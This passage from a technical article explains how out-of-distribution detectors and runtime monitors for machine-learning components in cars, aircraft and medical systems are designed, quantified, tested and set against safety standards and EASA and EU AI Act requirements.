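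A clinic often has more time to respond. If a detector rejects a routine chest X-ray, the software can withhold its answer until a radiologist reads the image, minutes or hours later. The delay matters more when the patient may be having a stroke. In online adaptive radiotherapy, staff adjust the treatment plan while the patient is on the table, so they have only minutes to correct a bad outline of a tumor or organ. A surgical robot may have no time. Freezing while pulling on tissue or releasing a clamp can injure the patient, so engineers have to define a safe response for each phase of the operation.

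The fallback should not need the model whose output the monitor has just rejected. A car that uses the same camera network to find the shoulder may steer into whatever caused the network to fail. Hodge and colleagues describe a design that calculates which states the system could soon reach and hands control to a simpler safety controller if any of them is dangerous. Another design, FORTRESS, uses large pretrained models to generate a fallback plan at runtime. It treats a plan as safe if the plan avoids known failure states, so this check offers little assurance in a situation that nobody foresaw.

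### The operational design domain and the training data

The ODD is a written specification. For the runway detector, Dario and colleagues require a runway with distinctive markings, an aircraft within the standard approach to exactly one runway, a full view of that runway, and clear daylight without bad weather. An image either meets these conditions or doesn't, however common it is. The training distribution, which nobody writes down, depends on which images the developers collected and how often each kind appears.

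Hodge and colleagues draw the operational design domain as a region C within W, which is everything the system could meet in the real world. The trained model covers a smaller region M inside C. M has gaps, labelled B, where training failed to teach the model something. For a fully self-driving car with no limits on where it can go, C would have to be as large as W.

| Where the input falls | Example | What might catch it |
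| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside C | A Chinese sign seen by a car built for Europe | A location check or an OOD detector |
| Inside C but outside M | A sign that appears in very few training images | An OOD detector, if the sign's features look unusual |
| In a gap B inside M | A sign that the network failed to learn because of its training settings | A monitor for wrong predictions, or better testing before release |
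| Inside M, outside the gaps | An ordinary stop sign | Nothing needs to |

The drawing leaves out training data from outside the ODD. When Dario and colleagues checked 12,212 runway training images against the standard approach, only about 64% were inside it, and they removed the rest. If they had kept those images, a detector fitted to the full set would have learned to treat views from outside the ODD as in-distribution, and only a check on the written conditions could have rejected them.

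Checks on written conditions are also easier to verify and certify than learned detectors, because they compare measurements with fixed rules. However, they need a sensor for each condition, and many conditions are hard to write as rules. Developers often choose machine learning because they cannot specify the task completely.

Hodge and colleagues point out that a system may handle an input outside the ODD correctly, but the safety case gives no reason to expect this. If tests show that the model is weak in part of the ODD, engineers can collect more data or shrink the ODD. Shrinking it takes less work, but the system then has to recognise when it has left the smaller domain.

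### Filters, wrappers and shared failures

Hodge and colleagues call a detector a *filter* if it is part of the model and a *wrapper* if it is a second algorithm around the model. A filter is efficient because only one algorithm has to run, but its performance is tightly coupled to the model's. They describe a wrapper's predictions as independent, but add that wrappers are often specific to one model.

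"Independent" is too strong for many wrappers. The review classes the Mahalanobis distance as a wrapper, even though it is computed from the classifier's own features. The review also lists maximum softmax probability as a filter in one place and a wrapper in another. An engineer therefore can't tell from the labels whether the model and its monitor are likely to fail together.

A monitor that uses the model's features can fail because those features are wrong. The surgical-instrument classifier placed unfamiliar tools next to graspers in feature space and gave the wrong answer. A distance measured in that space would have made the tools look familiar. In the runway experiment, the monitor on the network's outputs caught only about 6% of the errors caused by heavy noise, while the check on the raw image caught them all. Dario and colleagues explain that monitors tied to the model are more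 sensitive to whatever disturbs the model, and recommend checking the input first.

To see what this costs, suppose a model is wrong once in 1,000 inputs and an independent monitor misses 10% of errors. Then

1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000

so one input in 10,000 produces a wrong prediction that the system accepts. The calculation holds only if the 10% applies to the errors that this model makes in operation. Developers usually measure the miss rate on a test set, which may contain few of the conditions that defeat both components. Let e be the model's error rate, m the monitor's measured miss rate, and s the share of operational errors whose cause also blinds the monitor. The rate of accepted errors is

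e × (s + (1 − s)m)

| Share of errors with a shared cause | Accepted errors per 10,000 inputs, m = 10% | Accepted errors per 10,000 inputs, m = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.0 | 0 |
| 5% | 1.45 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 2 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 |

If 20% of the errors share a cause with the monitor's failures to catch them, the monitor accepts nearly three times as many errors as the simple calculation predicts. Improving its test-set score hardly helps, since even a perfect score leaves two accepted errors in 10,000.

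A detector and the network it monitors may fail from a shared cause, such as a dirty camera, a mistake in the training labels or a faulty processor that runs both programs. Networks trained on the same images also learn much the same things. Hodge and colleagues consider ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout insufficient for most safety-critical use at run time.

Using a different sensor can remove some shared causes of failure, but that sensor must also be able to detect the problem. In a real aircraft, the runway system's position check could use satellite and motion sensors, which have little in common with the camera. But this check could not detect the noisy images, because the aircraft was in the correct position.

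### Turning a hazard into a requirement

Hodge and colleagues want teams to set measurable targets for a detector's error rates when they specify the system, before they choose a detector, because alarms affect the design of everything downstream.

A detector's target miss rate should depend on how often the hazard occurs and how many accidents are acceptable. Suppose a car meets a dangerous unfamiliar obstacle once in 1,000 hours, and its makers accept at most one collision from this cause in 100,000 hours. The car meets 100 such obstacles in that time, so the whole system may fail on only one of them. If every miss leads to a collision and every correct alarm prevents one, the detector may miss 1% of the obstacles. If the car still hits the obstacle after 0.5% of correct alarms, perhaps because the road is wet, the detector may miss only about 0.5%.

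A usable requirement also specifies which objects the car must respond to and by what distance. For example, it could require the car to treat any unfamiliar object more than half a metre high in its lane as an obstacle by the time it is 65 metres away, in at least 99% of encounters. The requirement must also limit unnecessary braking, because ordinary frames vastly outnumber unfamiliar ones. A target for AUROC would not specify the objects, the distance, the detection rate or the braking limit.

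### How many cases are enough

Suppose a developer tests the detector on n independent obstacles and it catches all of them. If its true miss rate were p, the chance of this result would be

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a detector misses 1% of out-of-distribution inputs, the chance that it misses none of n independent test cases falls below 5% at n = 299. About 300 cases without a miss therefore support a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence, and about 3,000 support a rate below 0.1%. After n cases without a miss, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 3/n. If the detector misses one case, the 1% claim requires 473 cases instead of 299.

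If dangerous obstacles appear once in 1,000 hours of driving, collecting 300 of them would take about 300,000 hours, and collecting 3,000 would take about three million. Developers will therefore have to stage or simulate most of the cases.

The cases also have to be independent. Thirty frames of one sofa are closer to one case than to thirty. The runway test set has 2,212 images but only 79 runways, and Dario and colleagues consider images of the same runway so similar that they never split them between training and validation. If a monitor missed nothing on a set of unfamiliar images with this structure, the upper limit on its miss rate would be 0.14% if every image counted as a separate case, but 3.7% if each runway counted as one.

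More test cases don't help if they don't represent the obstacles the system will meet. Suppose 270 of the 300 obstacles are pieces of debris and 30 are animals. With no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate for animals alone is 9.5%, so the 1% claim is unsafe on a road where most of the unfamiliar obstacles are animals. No calculation can account for a kind of obstacle that nobody thought to include. The developer also needs new test cases after adjusting the threshold on the old ones, or after retraining a model whose features the detector uses.

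### Safety cases and real systems

A safety case has to explain how these numbers relate to the hazard, given the fallback and its timing. It also has to state assumptions that the developer can check during operation, such as how often unfamiliar obstacles appear. Hodge and colleagues describe the safety case as a document that people maintain for as long as the system runs, because logged violations may invalidate its argument. They cite a criticism that safety cases rely on general patterns that do not show how evidence about a machine-learning component affects the safety of the whole system.

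SMIRK, an emergency braking system designed to avoid hitting pedestrians, has a complete published safety case. Henriksson designed its outlier detector, which uses the reconstruction error of an autoencoder. The dataset comes from a driving simulator, so SMIRK is a useful example of how to write a safety case but weak evidence about performance on real roads.

Published evidence from detectors in routine service is harder to find. The liver study tested its detectors on a network that a cancer centre already used, but did not let them control clinical decisions. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes several systems in its guidance, including a visual landing aid developed with the company Daedalean, but it calls them demonstrators and has only partly applied the guidance to them.

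### What standards and regulators ask for

Standards are generally voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. ISO 26262 is the main functional-safety standard for cars. Under it, engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often it can arise and how well people can control it, and the rating determines how much risk reduction the system needs. Henriksson reports that at the strictest level, roughly two thirds of the standard's software techniques either do not apply to machine learning or need adapting. One of these is fault injection, in which engineers corrupt a value to test whether the software handles the error. The test reveals very little when the value is one of a network's millions of weights.

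ISO 21448 is closer to the problem of OOD inputs, because it aims to reduce the risk of encountering unknown unsafe scenarios. Henriksson notes that neither ISO 21448 nor ISO/PAS 8800, a document on AI in road vehicles, explains how to evaluate safety measures for deep learning. ISO/PAS 8800 was still in preparation in 2023, so the criticism may not apply to its final text.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to monitor it and deal with anomalies and unexpected performance, but it does not require an OOD detector. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment has moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

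The Act applies to aircraft through aviation law. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026, but EASA's (2026) list of recent work for a September conference does not include one.

The most specific requests about monitoring are in the concept paper that EASA published in March 2024, which covers AI that assists people or works with them. An applicant "should" design the system so that it can:

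- monitor whether its inputs stay within the ODD, in both range and distribution
- monitor whether its outputs stay within the specified performance limits
- give a level of confidence in its outputs and monitor whether that level is acceptable
- record the results of this monitoring.

A detector that scores one input at a time can miss a change in the distribution of inputs. For example, if every image in an hour of flight is dark but just bright enough to pass, the detector would raise no alarm, even though the distribution of images over that hour is very different from that of the data used to support the performance claim.

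These objectives are advice. The concept paper states that it is neither definitive nor detailed guidance, although Stefani (2026) writes that the guidelines "mandate" proof that the ODD is complete. It gives applicants an early view of what EASA may expect, and EASA can refer to it in an individual certification project. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, writes that the concept paper offers little help in turning assumptions about the whole system's operation into evidence about the neural network. In June 2026, EASA released a proposed new version for a ten-week consultation, which extends the guidance to more autonomous systems and to other techniques, including reinforcement learning.

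The 2024 paper is more detailed about records. EASA expects recording to start no later than the AI system does and to capture enough data to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs around any deviation. An airborne system needs a memory that can survive a crash, for use in accident investigation. The developer can also use data from everyday flights to check whether the inputs have drifted from the conditions assumed in the ODD.
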